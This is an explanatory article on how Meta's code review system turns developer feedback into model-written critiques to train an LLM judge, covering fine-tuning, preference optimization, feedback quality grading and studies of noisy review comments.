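# Rewriting Developer Feedback into Critiques to Train LLM Judges: Quality Filtering and Synthetic Labels

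## Judge models, critiques and developer feedback

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the output of another model. Companies and researchers use judge models to compare systems, filter out bad answers before users see them, and produce scores for training other models. One way to give a judge a standard of good and bad is to collect reactions from people who use the outputs, such as software developers, and train the judge to reproduce those reactions.

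Developers' reactions are often too short or unclear to train a judge on directly, so some teams use a second language model to grade each reaction for usefulness and rewrite it as a short critique. The best-documented case is a code review system at Meta, which Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Note on Code Quality Score*. Because the judge trains on the rewriter's critiques instead of the developers' own words, it is hard to tell how much of its behavior comes from each.

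### What a judge model produces

Mechanically, a judge is a language model with a particular kind of prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges for programming tasks, puts it in one line:

$$J \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(p \oplus r \oplus q)$$

Here $p$ is the programming task, $r$ is the answer or answers under evaluation, $q$ is the instruction to act as a judge, and $\oplus$ joins the three into one prompt. The model's output is the judgment $J$.

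That judgment can take many forms, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes rankings and multiple-choice selections among them. Three are relevant here. A score is a number for a single output, such as 7 out of 10. A verdict names the better of two outputs. A critique is a short written statement of what is right or wrong with a particular output.

Judges often combine a critique with a verdict. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training, reprints a well-known prompt under which the judge compares two answers, gives a short explanation, and then outputs a letter for the winner or for a tie. A judge that writes a critique before its verdict, and whose verdicts serve as rewards for training, is called a generative reward model. Older reward models output only a number.

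A judge's verdict often doesn't depend on its critique. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can guess the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the critiques of several judges with critiques that humans had written for the same pairs of answers, and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the right one on the grounds that both are factually correct and the winner is better organised, but the human critic had picked it because the other answer contained historical errors.

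### Why a critique carries more than a vote

A thumbs up or thumbs down conveys at most one bit of information, and usually less. If developers approve 60% of outputs, a vote carries about 0.97 bits on average; if they approve 95%, it carries about 0.29, because most votes are predictable. Text has no such limit, and Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a written remark can locate an error, name the constraint that an answer violated, or suggest a fix.

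The bigger problem with votes is that they are ambiguous. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a study of how to learn rewards from human preferences, points out that when several features of an output matter, a binary choice doesn't show which of them decided it. The same problem arises in code review. Wong and colleagues give two examples of bad output from a code review model. One was a warning about a memory leak in a line of C++ that allocates no memory, because it builds an object in space the program already holds. The other was a suggestion to move a simple, repeated data fetch into a shared helper function, which was possible but pointless. A developer might well give both a thumbs down, although the first is false and the second is merely not worth anyone's time. A judge that sees only the votes needs many more examples to learn the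 difference.

Two papers have measured how much the extra information in written feedback is worth, though on related tasks rather than on training judges. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had a model revise its summaries using human remarks, kept the revision closest to each remark, and trained the model on the results. With 100 remarks, a version of GPT-3 learned to write summaries of roughly human quality. In *LILO* (2025), a decision maker's written messages steer a search for the best option, and in experiments a single message was worth more than as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. A message can take more effort to write than a comparison takes to make, so this ratio is little guide to how much effort written feedback saves.

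Written feedback can be vague. A detailed remark may still leave the reader unsure whether its author approved, while a vote gives a clear preference but little other information. To avoid this vagueness, *Causally Robust Reward Learning* keeps the comparison and adds a written reason to it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that learning from language and comparisons together worked better than learning from either alone.

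### A code change and four reactions to it

Before a change enters a shared codebase, a colleague of the author usually reads and comments on it, a practice called code review. The reviewer reads a diff, which lists the differences between the old and new versions of a file. A diff has a minus sign before each removed line, a plus sign before each added line, and a few unchanged lines around them for context. Here is an invented example:

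```
Greeter.java
  10      String greet(String id) {
  11          User user = users.find(id);
  12          if (user == null) return "Hello, guest";
  13  -       return "Hello, " + user.name();
  13  +       return "Hello, " + user.displayName();
  14      }
```

The author has changed which name the greeting shows. A code review model takes a diff like this as input and returns a list of problems. Each of these is a review issue. In the Meta system an issue consists of a function name, a file, a line number, a tag for the type of problem, and a rationale, which the prompt wants in a polite tone and in the form of a question. For the change above, a model might return this:

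```
Function:  greet
File:      Greeter.java
Line:      13
Tag:       NullCheck
Rationale: user may be null if no account matches the id.
           Would it be safer to check before calling displayName()?
```

The issue is wrong, though it sounds sensible. If the search finds no account, `user` is null (the programming term for "no value"), and line 12 returns a greeting for guests, so line 13 never runs.

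The developer now sees the issue next to the code, with two buttons for voting and a text box. Developer feedback is the vote and, sometimes, a written remark.

- A bare thumbs down. The developer disagrees, and the reason could be that the issue is false, trivial, badly worded or on the wrong line.
- A thumbs down and "no". The remark repeats the vote.
- A thumbs down and "wrong, the null case is handled on line 12". This is a complete reason, and anyone with the diff can check it.
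- A thumbs down and "who switched this thing on, I have a release today". The irritation is real, but it may have nothing to do with the null check.

Only the third can be used to train a judge as it is. Real remarks also mix the types. For example, "ugh, again. see 12" complains about the tool, but it also gives the whole reason to a reader who has the code open and can guess that 12 is a line number. A filter that removes rude or very short remarks would discard that reason. The useful reason is often missing, cryptic or mixed with annoyance, and Wong and colleagues had to tell their rewriter that the text box might be empty. Many developers never respond to an issue at all.

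### Three kinds of remark that look alike

Code review produces several sorts of short text about code, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

| Term | Who writes it | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comment | A human reviewer | Someone's code | "Please add a test for an unknown id." |
| Review issue | A code review model | Someone's code | "user may be null. Would it be safer to check?" |
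| Developer feedback | A developer who received a review issue | The review issue | "wrong, the null case is handled on line 12" |

The word "nit" can mean opposite things in different rows. In a review comment, a reviewer uses it to mark a small flaw in the code that the author may want to fix, but a developer who writes it under a review issue most likely means that the model should not have raised the issue. The correct rewrite depends on the kind of remark, so Wong and colleagues gave the language model one prompt for rewriting review comments and another for developer feedback.

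The distinction also limits what the evidence can show. Researchers have for years trained and tested models on the large numbers of review comments in public GitHub projects, but reactions to a model's review issues are mostly in the logs of the companies that run the tools. Much of what is known about unclear or useless remarks in code review therefore concerns review comments and applies to developer feedback only by analogy. The analogy is decent for judging whether a model can understand terse technical prose, but weaker for explaining why people write what they do. A reviewer writes to a colleague who will read the comment and probably answer it, while a developer who types "no" into a feedback box may not expect anyone to read it.

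### How text becomes training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a model to reproduce given target texts. Each example has an input and a target. For a judge of code review, the input could be the diff and the review issue above, and the target this critique: "The issue is wrong, because line 12 already returns when user is null." Training adjusts the model so that each token of the target (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the input and the tokens before it. In symbols, it lowers

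$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability. The tokens of the input don't count towards this sum. As Lambert puts it, the completions are what the model actually learns from. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a target is true, or whether the developer would have agreed with it. If a rewriter composed the critique, the judge learns the rewriter's reasons along with its phrasing.

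A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, with the better one marked. Suppose the code review model runs twice on the diff above. One run returns the false warning about null, and the other suggests that the text "Hello, guest" might be clearer as a named constant. The suggestion is minor but correct, so it becomes the chosen output and the warning becomes the rejected one. A person can mark the better output, or a judge model can do it by scoring both.

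Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference. Write $s(y)$ for the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of an output $y$:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

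For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the quantity to lower is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference. At the start the model and the reference are identical, both shifts are zero, and the loss is 0.693. Say that training doubles the probability of the remark about the constant and halves that of the null warning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. Only the gap between the two counts. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both outputs can fall, so long as the rejected one falls further.

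SFT needs someone to write the right answer, while DPO needs only a ranking of answers that a model has already produced. A judge trained by SFT on critiques can supply that ranking for another model's DPO, but any fault in the critiques then passes to that model too.

### Where the idea of training on critiques came from

In 2023 the strongest judge available was GPT-4, and using it meant paying OpenAI, sending it data and accepting any changes it made to the service. In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) set out to train a judge that anyone could run. They collected user questions, had ten models of varying quality answer them, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers and explain the scores. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on these evaluations. In the revised version of the paper, the smaller model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 36,000 examples.

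In one experiment on critiques, they removed the explanations from the training data, kept the judgments, and trained again. They tested each judge by showing it every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and counted agreement only if both verdicts matched the human one.

| Training data | Agreement with humans, reference answer supplied | Agreement with humans, no reference answer |
|---|---|---|
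| Judgments and explanations | 70.56% | 58.81% |
| Judgments only | 60.19% | 51.56% |

Seven to ten points is a large loss. Ke and colleagues compare the explanations to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model may have learned from the explanations what good answers look like, or they may simply have let it reason before each verdict. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

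No human wrote any of those explanations, either. The result supports training a judge on reasons, but it doesn't show whether people's reasons would work better than a strong model's. Wong and colleagues took *CritiqueLLM* as their precedent but replaced GPT-4's evaluations with developers' remarks, which is a bigger change than it may seem. Ke and colleagues said that good human critiques were hard to collect for their questions.

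Specialised critics of this kind have not become common since. Lambert, whose book was last revised in September 2026, finds that documented training recipes rarely use them because the leading general models now get extensive training as judges. Lambert makes one exception, for tasks that depend on a lot of private information. A large company's codebase is such information, as are its developers' opinions about which review issues are worth reading.

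## How Meta's pipeline turns feedback into critiques

In the Code Quality Score system, an issue collector reads a diff and lists possible review issues. An issue validator then scores each issue and hides those that score too low. The scores come from the judge model, which Wong and colleagues trained on critiques that a rewriter had made from developer feedback.

The collector, the rewriter and the judge all began as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model Meta had released openly. Meta trained the collector and the judge further, but gave the rewriter only a prompt.

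### A first collector, trained on human reviews

Wong and colleagues first built the collector, a model that produces review issues for developers to react to. To train it, they took code changes from the previous two years at Meta and kept those that had more than one review comment and were meant to fix code quality problems. They excluded changes that bots had written or that existed only for testing. This left about 6,000 changes in seven programming languages, mostly Python, C++ and PHP. They gave each review comment the same fields as a review issue so that the collector could learn to write in that form.

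Many of the comments were too vague or too trivial to learn from. Wong and colleagues therefore passed them through a Llama model with a long prompt. The model first guesses what the reviewer meant, and it may put forward several hypotheses. It then answers five questions:

- Is the comment about this change or about something outside it?
- Does it depend on a link?
- Does it state a problem or only ask about one?
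- Can the author act on it?
- Is it a nitpick?

If the comment seems good, the model checks its hypotheses against the code and rewrites the confirmed ones as a short rationale. Wong and colleagues dropped the bad comments and had about 5,000 diffs left, each with a cleaned-up review.

They then trained the collector on these by SFT. Its prompt lists twelve tags, from "Typo" to "ResourceLeak", and the model can make up others. The tag "NullCheck" in the earlier example is not on the list, so the collector would have had to invent it. The training hardly changed how well the model found issues, so the beta testers who came next reacted to a reviewer not much better than the original Llama.

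### Why developers wrote critiques

Meta released this collector to a group of developers and asked them to vote on each issue and write a comment about it. The team collected feedback on about 1,500 diffs. The developer from the earlier example, whose greeting code drew a false warning that `user` may be null, might vote thumbs down and type "ugh, again. see 12".

Wong and colleagues found developers less willing to compare two reviews of the same diff than to criticize a single review, though comparisons would have directly supplied preference pairs for DPO. They give no figures, but the reason is probably that comparing takes more work. A developer who wrote a change already knows, for example, that line 12 handles the null case, and can dismiss a warning about it in seconds. To compare two reviews, the developer has to check every issue in both, then decide whether two small correct remarks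 are worth more than one important remark next to a false alarm.

Because DPO trains on pairs rather than critiques, the team trained the judge to learn from the critiques how developers assess an issue. The judge could then score as many issues as DPO needed.

A stronger model could have done the judging without help from developers. GPT-4 wrote the training critiques for Ke and colleagues, whose method Meta followed. Wong and colleagues report that a restricted license kept them from using closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude to produce training signals. They don't identify the clause, but it may resemble the companies' public terms. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, except for models that mainly classify or organize data and that the customer doesn't share with others. A judge might qualify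 for the exception, but the collector probably would not because it writes reviews. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also forbid customers from using its services to train competing models. Meta has more reason than most companies to be careful because it develops Llama. Its team did use closed models in tests, which involved no training.

Open models did not have this problem, but Wong and colleagues found that the ones they tried without further training were worse judges than the model they trained on developer feedback.

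### The rewriting prompt, field by field

The rewriter receives the diff, the review issue and the developer feedback. For the null warning, the feedback part of the input would look like this:

```
human sentiment:          negative
human feedback comments:  ugh, again. see 12
```

"Human sentiment" is the vote, and "human feedback comments" is the written remark, if there is one.

The model writes out its thoughts and then fills in two fields. A plausible answer here would be:

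```
human_feedback_quality: 4
critique: The issue is wrong, because line 12 already returns
          when user is null.
```

The first field is the feedback quality score, from 0 to 5. According to the prompt, good feedback specifically points out the problem in the code review, and a 0 means the model did not understand the feedback at all. The prompt does not describe the levels in between. Another run of the same model could give "see 12" a 2 because the remark is so short, and that score would also be consistent with the prompt.

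The second field is the critique, which must be one sentence. The model is told to rewrite the feedback using its own knowledge of software engineering. It needs that knowledge to work out that "12" is a line number and that line 12 makes the warning false. But the instruction also allows it to add reasons the developer never had in mind.

When feedback is poor or missing, the prompt has the model write its own critique to fit the vote. Suppose the developer had clicked thumbs down and typed nothing. The rewriter might find line 12 without help and produce the same sentence as before, or it might object that the question is too vague. Either would be an invented critique, one the rewriter composes because the developer gave no usable reason. Invented critiques go into the same field as rewritten remarks, and the output has no field for where the reason came from. The quality score only partly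 fills this gap, because the prompt doesn't specify a score for an empty remark.

Wong and colleagues were stricter in the prompt they used earlier for review comments.

| | Prompt for review comments | Prompt for developer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text to rewrite | A colleague's comment on code | A developer's reaction to a review issue |
| Grade | Good or bad | 0 to 5 |
| Basis for the grade | Five questions and a list of typical faults | One sentence on what good feedback does |
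| Check against the code | The model tests its hypotheses about the comment | The model only has to understand the code |
| If the text is poor | No rewrite | The model writes its own critique |
| Model trained on the result | Collector | Judge |

The missing check matters when a remark makes a claim about the code. If the developer had misread the file and typed "see 11", the rewriter could have stated the mistake as fact in a sentence about line 11. But there is a case for leaving the check out, because Wong and colleagues wanted the judge to imitate how developers assess an issue, and much of that is opinion. For example, "not worth fixing" is a good reason for a thumbs down, but the diff can't confirm it.

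It is harder to explain why the pipeline drops bad review comments without rewriting them, but turns bad feedback on issues into well-formed critiques that someone has to remove afterwards.

### Whether invented critiques reached the judge

Wong and colleagues write that they filtered out feedback with low-quality critiques and trained on the rest. Yet their prompt has the model fill in a critique for this sort of feedback. They don't report the cutoff they used or how many of the final critiques the model invented.

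The two statements are compatible, but their implications for the judge depend on the cutoff. If the team dropped everything with a quality score below 3, for example, nearly all invented critiques were removed with the feedback they replaced, and the instruction only kept the output format complete. If they dropped only scores of 0, an invented critique for a remark like "no" could have stayed in. They may also have filtered on the quality of the rewritten sentence, and a fluent invention would then pass easily. Their wording doesn't rule this out, because they use "critique" for both what the developer typed and what the rewriter made of it.

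The published counts allow a rough estimate of how strict the filter was. In Meta's tests, the collector at this stage reported 130 issues on about 80 diffs, or 1.6 per diff. At that rate, the 1,500 diffs in the beta test would have produced about 2,400 issues. The judge's training set had about 1,600 critiques, two thirds of that number. The missing third includes issues that nobody responded to, feedback that the team set aside for testing, and everything the filter removed, so the filter was probably lenient. Either most beta testers wrote usable remarks, which is possible since Meta had asked them to, or a fair number of invented critiques got through. The estimate would be off if the beta testers' diffs were longer than the test diffs and produced more issues.

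The printed prompts may also differ from the ones Meta ran. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues discuss cases where a judge scores an issue −1, but none of the printed prompts defines that score.

Ke and colleagues also filtered their machine-written critiques. For comparisons without a reference answer, they had GPT-4 reach each verdict in two different ways and discarded the 7.7% of cases where the verdicts conflicted. When they skipped this step, the trained judge's agreement with humans fell by 4.4 points on comparisons with a reference answer and by 1.4 points on those without. Even a small share of bad critiques can evidently do harm. Wong and colleagues don't describe any independent check on their rewriter's output.

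### Training the judge

The judge's input is the diff and the collector's review, and its training target is the rewriter's critique, so its training data doesn't include the developer's original wording, such as "ugh, again. see 12". All 1,600 targets are therefore synthetic labels, meaning that a model wrote them wholly or in part, whether or not a developer supplied the reason.

The pipeline has three training runs. A step is one update of the model, and the batch is the number of examples it learns from per step.

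| Training run | Starts from | Data | Batch | Best result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector, SFT | Original Llama | 5,000 diffs with reviews | 64 | 1 pass, about 80 steps |
| Judge, SFT | Original Llama | 1,600 critiques | 32 | 4 passes, about 200 steps |
| Collector, DPO | Collector after SFT | 8,400 preference pairs | 32 | 400 steps, about 1.5 passes |

The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was 2 × 10⁻⁷ in all three runs. Ke and colleagues used a peak rate 300 times as high and trained for about 2,800 steps. The comparison is rough because their model was less than a tenth the size, and smaller models can usually be trained at higher rates. Still, 200 steps at such a low rate change a model only slightly, so the judge must have kept most of the original Llama's behavior.

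The judge's training also didn't match how Meta used it. *A Note on the Code Quality Score System*, in the abstract of its version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes the judge as a model that provides critiques of generated reviews. But the pipeline uses it to score each issue from 0 to 10, and developers had given only votes and remarks, not scores. Wong and colleagues expected the skill to carry over, citing Ke and colleagues, who found that a model trained on a small set of good critiques gives finer scores. However, the critiques in that earlier work contained scores or verdicts, so Ke's judge was trained on the task it later performed. Meta's judge had to rely on the prompt and the original Llama for what a 4 or a 7 means.

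### Scoring issues to make preference pairs

Meta first used the judge to improve the collector. The collector wrote ten reviews of each of the 5,000 reviewed diffs at a high temperature, which makes a model's outputs more varied. The judge then scored every issue in every review. It gave 8 to 10 to correct issues about major bugs or security, 3 to 7 to correct issues about minor matters such as style and readability, and 0 to issues that were entirely wrong. The scores therefore measure importance as well as correctness.

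In this task's output format, the judge marks the issue as valid or invalid, then gives the score, and then writes the reason for the score. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason can't influence the score. Giving the score before the reason is odd for a judge trained on critiques, because a generative reward model writes the critique first.

To build the pairs, Wong and colleagues compared issues from different reviews of the same diff. Write $j(a)$ for the judge's score of issue $a$. Two issues $a$ and $b$ form a pair, with $a$ as the chosen one, if they have the same tag and

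$$j(a) - j(b) \ge \delta.$$

The team set the threshold $\delta$ by experiment and does not give its value. The printed pseudocode differs slightly in that it tests the absolute difference $|j(a) - j(b)|$ and always marks $a$ as chosen, even when $b$ has the higher score. Running it as printed would train the collector on wrong labels, or on each pair twice with opposite labels that cancel out. This is most likely a mistake in the write-up, since the team describes the winner of each pair as the correct issue and the loser as the incorrect one.

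Suppose one of the 5,000 diffs changes a page that shows invoices. In one review, the collector warns that `customer` may be null on line 20, although line 18 already handles that case. In another, it warns that `order` may be null on line 31, and nothing in the code prevents that. Both issues have the tag "NullCheck". A judge that has learned from the greeting example to recognize false null warnings could give the `customer` warning a 0 and the `order` warning a 7. If $\delta$ is 3, the two become a preference pair, and DPO makes warnings like the one about `order` more probable relative to warnings like the one about `customer`. An irritated four-word remark about a greeting can therefore affect what the collector writes about invoices, although one remark among 1,600 won't do much by itself.

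The procedure produced about 8,400 pairs, or 1.7 per diff, although ten reviews can form 45 pairs. Most possible pairs evidently shared no tag or differed too little in score.

Both issues in a pair have the same tag, so a null warning is never paired with, say, a complaint about documentation. The collector can learn which null warnings are better than others. But if developers find documentation complaints in general a waste of time, no pair shows this directly, even when the judge has learned this dislike and scores such complaints lower. A low opinion of a whole type of issue can take full effect only in the filter.

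For the DPO run, Wong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. This parameter controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. They chose DPO partly because the main alternative would have required a separate reward model, which they didn't want to train on so little data.

### Filtering issues before developers see them

In the finished system, the judge scores each new issue again before it reaches the developer. The prompt is similar to the one for making pairs, but it adds guidance on the collector's common mistakes. For example, a complaint about a function's documentation is invalid if the function already has any description, however poor. A warning about division by zero is invalid if the variable isn't a divisor or the code has already ruled out zero. The judge also has to record its thinking at length in a field called "motivation".

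People at Meta wrote these rules into the prompt by hand, so the judge did not have to learn them from critiques. They also wrote the last layer by hand, a large set of fixed filters for particular tags and programming languages, because the collector's accuracy varied across tags and languages. An issue has to pass the judge's threshold and all the fixed filters. When the system holds back an annoying documentation complaint, the developer can't tell whether the cause was developer feedback, the prompt or a fixed filter.

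The filters remove most of what the collector finds, including many valid issues, but a much higher share of what remains is valid. Wong and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because developers wanted the issues they saw to be right and didn't mind if the system missed some. They have released the system to more than 5,000 engineers at Meta.

If the greeting code were reviewed again, the collector might well repeat its warning about `user`. Ideally, the judge would now score the warning 0, which would hide it from the developer. But developers can't vote on hidden issues, so the later rounds of feedback that Meta plans to train on will contain no reactions to them, and no one will notice if the judge hides a correct warning.

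Wong and colleagues don't publish the score an issue needs to pass. A similar threshold has larger consequences in another Meta system. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that helps approve low-risk changes, some of which then enter the codebase without human review. The model can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

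## What makes feedback good, and how well models can grade it

Meta's rewriter gives each piece of developer feedback a single quality score, even though feedback can be good in one way and bad in another. A comment might be clear but false, or correct but too vague to teach a judge anything.

### Five properties behind one score

For training a judge, at least five properties matter:

- Intelligible: a reader who has the code open can tell what the developer means.
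- Specific: the remark names what is wrong or right with this particular review issue.
- Correct: what it says about the code is true.
- Actionable: it implies what the code review model should have done, such as raising no issue or pointing to another line.
- Inferable: the judge's input contains the facts that the remark relies on.

"Wrong, the null case is handled on line 12", from the greeting example, has all five. Other remarks are harder to grade.

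Suppose the code review model correctly warns that `order` may be null on line 31. The developer votes thumbs down and writes "line 29 checks that", but line 29 checks `customer`. The remark is clear, specific and easy to check, but it is false, and a judge trained on it learns to reject a correct warning.

Now take a bare "no" under the false warning about `user` in the greeting code. The developer is right, but gives no reason.

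In a third case, the model warns that `account` may be null, and the developer answers "AccountStore throws an error before that can happen". This is true, but AccountStore is in another file, and Meta's judge is given only the diff and the review. It can't distinguish this change from one where nothing prevents the problem. So the remark can't teach it when such a warning is false, only that developers sometimes say another file prevents the problem. The judge may then write the same about code without that protection.

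| Remark | Intelligible | Specific | Correct | Actionable | Inferable | Likely score under Meta's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "line 29 checks that" (it doesn't) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| "no" (the issue is false) | Yes | No | Yes | Barely | Yes | Low |
| "AccountStore throws an error before that can happen" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| "good catch" (the issue is real) | Yes | No | Yes | Barely | Yes | Low |

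The last column follows from Meta's criterion that good feedback should specifically point out the problem in the code review. This rewards specificity, and feedback that the model didn't understand gets a 0, which covers intelligibility. The prompt doesn't mention the other three properties, so even the false remark about line 29 can score high. Of the three thumbs-down remarks in the table, only "no" gives a verdict that is both right and possible to reach from the diff, but it would probably get the lowest score.

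The criterion also fits praise badly. A developer who agrees with an issue raised in a review has no problem with it to point out, so a grader applying the criterion literally would give a low score even to "good catch, this crashed in production last week". The rewriter may have applied the criterion less strictly. Wong and colleagues don't report quality scores separately for positive and negative feedback.

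Their earlier prompt, for review comments, included questions about action and outside context, which they left out here. Omitting the action question makes some sense, because nobody has to revise the review issue afterwards. But the question about outside context matters as much for the judge as for the collector, since both work from the diff.

For matters of taste, such as "not worth fixing", the closest thing to being correct is that other developers at the company would agree, and a single remark can't show whether they would.

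### How much review feedback is unusable

Several teams have counted bad examples among human review comments. Most of the counts use CodeReviewer, a large dataset that pairs GitHub diffs with reviewers' comments on them. Its makers had already cleaned it with fixed rules and a small trained classifier.

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) ran into the problem in *Code Review Automation*, while studying where review tools succeed and fail. They inspected 2,291 outputs of three tools and discarded 574 (25%) because the underlying test examples were faulty. In most of these examples, the reviewer's comment was unclear or didn't ask for a change. One comment read "ah, ok, that would be clearer", which makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation.

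Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, labeled 270 comments from CodeReviewer's training data and classified 98 (36%) as noisy, meaning they were unclear or did not request an applicable change. Using data from Tufano and colleagues, they also calculated a rate of 32% for CodeReviewer alone.

The most recent count, from *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026), is also the highest. The paper drew 383 pairs from the same training data and applied a stricter test, which was whether a model that has seen only the diff would be expected to produce the comment as useful feedback. Of these pairs, 184 (48%) failed, and the paper sorted them into three categories.

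| Category | Comments | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic ambiguity | 25 | Unclear or incomplete comments (20) |
| Lack of actionability | 98 | Questions that propose no change (56); descriptions and acknowledgments (32) |
| Context dependence | 61 | Comments that nobody could infer from the diff (44); comments about other code in the same file (14) |

The stricter test explains most of the difference from the earlier rates. If context-dependent comments counted as suitable, 123 of the 383 comments (32%) would be unsuitable. The context-dependent comments, about a sixth of the dataset, may be clear and useful, but a model couldn't have derived them from its input. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on them learns to guess. They also object to calling all the unsuitable comments noise, because asking questions and acknowledging a colleague's work are normal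 parts of code review.

These counts don't measure correctness. Liu and colleagues say that the comments they call valid may be technically wrong, since checking them would take expert knowledge of each project. The share of comments with all five properties must therefore be below 52%, by an unknown amount.

People don't fully agree on these labels either. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

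$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two reviewers in the 2026 study reached a kappa of 0.758. They found about half the comments unsuitable, so $p_e$ is about 0.5 and $p_o$ about 0.88, which means they disagreed on roughly 46 comments before discussing them. The annotators for *Too Noisy To Learn* reached 0.57 on their first 50 comments and 0.83 after discussing their disagreements. They then expanded their definition into a written guideline.

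A comment can pass all these tests and still be a poor example of a critique. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, surveyed 103 people with experience of code review and settled on three requirements for clarity: relevance, informativeness and expression. In their sample of comments from open-source projects, 28.8% fell short on at least one, most often informativeness. Their example, "please revert this change", tells the code's author what to do but not why, and a judge is supposed to learn the reason.

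The proportions are probably different for developer feedback. A developer reacting to a review issue has less reason to ask questions or thank anyone, and more to write just "no". Context dependence seems the most likely to carry over, because people who know a codebase will refer to other parts of it.

### How well models can filter

Centellas-Claros and colleagues had two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, sort their 383 comments into suitable and unsuitable. GPT-3.5 did best with a prompt that defined the two classes, added evaluation criteria, and showed the comment without the diff. Its precision was 0.71, meaning that 71% of the comments it kept were suitable. Its recall was 0.60, meaning that it kept 60% of all the suitable ones. In numbers of comments:

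| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 119 | 48 | 167 |
| Discarded | 80 | 136 | 216 |
| Total | 199 | 184 | 383 |

The filter reduced the share of bad comments from 48% to 29%, but it also discarded 80 good ones. Random labels gave a precision of 0.55.

GPT-4o-mini, with the same prompt, kept only 62 comments, about 53 of them suitable. Centellas-Claros and colleagues rank it below GPT-3.5 because it rejected so much. But for a team with plenty of data, a training set with 15% bad examples is better than one with 29%, even if the filter discards three quarters of the good comments. Meta trained its judge on only about 1,600 critiques, so it could hardly have used such a strict filter.

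Describing the three categories in the prompt helped little. With those descriptions, GPT-4o-mini kept 101 comments at a precision of 0.81, while GPT-3.5's precision fell to 0.65. Showing the diff generally made the results worse. When the prompt included the evaluation criteria, adding the diff lowered GPT-3.5's precision from 0.71 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar drop, and suspect that long prompts distracted the models. This is odd, because a grader needs the diff to tell whether a comment depends on another file. The result probably reflects the limits of these models rather than the value of the diff.

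Liu and colleagues noticed that models often accepted a comment because it contained technical terms. One such comment was a question about why `preexec_fn` had not been set in an earlier version, which looks specific but suggests no improvement. Graders of developer feedback are likely to make the same mistake, and a rewriter told to look for specific feedback could too.

Training a model for the task hasn't solved the problem either. Chen and colleagues built classifiers for their three requirements, and the best ones averaged a balanced accuracy of 73%, where guessing gives 50%.

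GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so these results are little evidence of how well a current model would recognize an unclear or unhelpful comment. Context dependence would remain a problem, because even a better model can't read a file that is missing from its input. To test whether a remark is inferable, the grader has to check it against the input the judge will receive. Giving the grader the whole codebase would let it confirm that AccountStore does throw an error, but that would make it more likely to keep the remark, even though the judge still wouldn't have the file.

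Even a rough filter can be worth using. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to filter the CodeReviewer training data for about $50, keeping 39,625 of 117,739 comments. They then used the remaining data to train a model to write review comments. Human raters gave its comments 4.27 out of 5 for informativeness, against 3.44 for a model trained on all the data. Filtering also made the model's comments more similar to human ones. A random subset of the same size brought no comparable gain in similarity, so that gain came from the selection and not from the smaller dataset. However, the filter had selected for something close to informativeness, and the raters did not check whether the comments were correct.

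### Why graders can agree and still keep different feedback

Meta's rewriter gave scores on a scale, so filtering by them requires a cutoff. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where to put it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the same model Meta used as its rewriter, scored 176,613 review comments from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness.

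Their early prompts produced almost all 9s and 10s. To spread out the scores, they described each criterion in detail and had the model first write what it considered a perfect comment on the same code to compare against. Meta's prompt doesn't include this step.

To check Llama's scores, two of the researchers scored 100 comments and settled their differences, and the team compared the result with Llama's. As a second check, GPT-5-nano and MiniMax-M2.5 scored a curated set of 1,668 comments with the same prompt as Llama.

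| Comparison | Relevance | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and the two researchers, kappa | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The same, with credit for near misses | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
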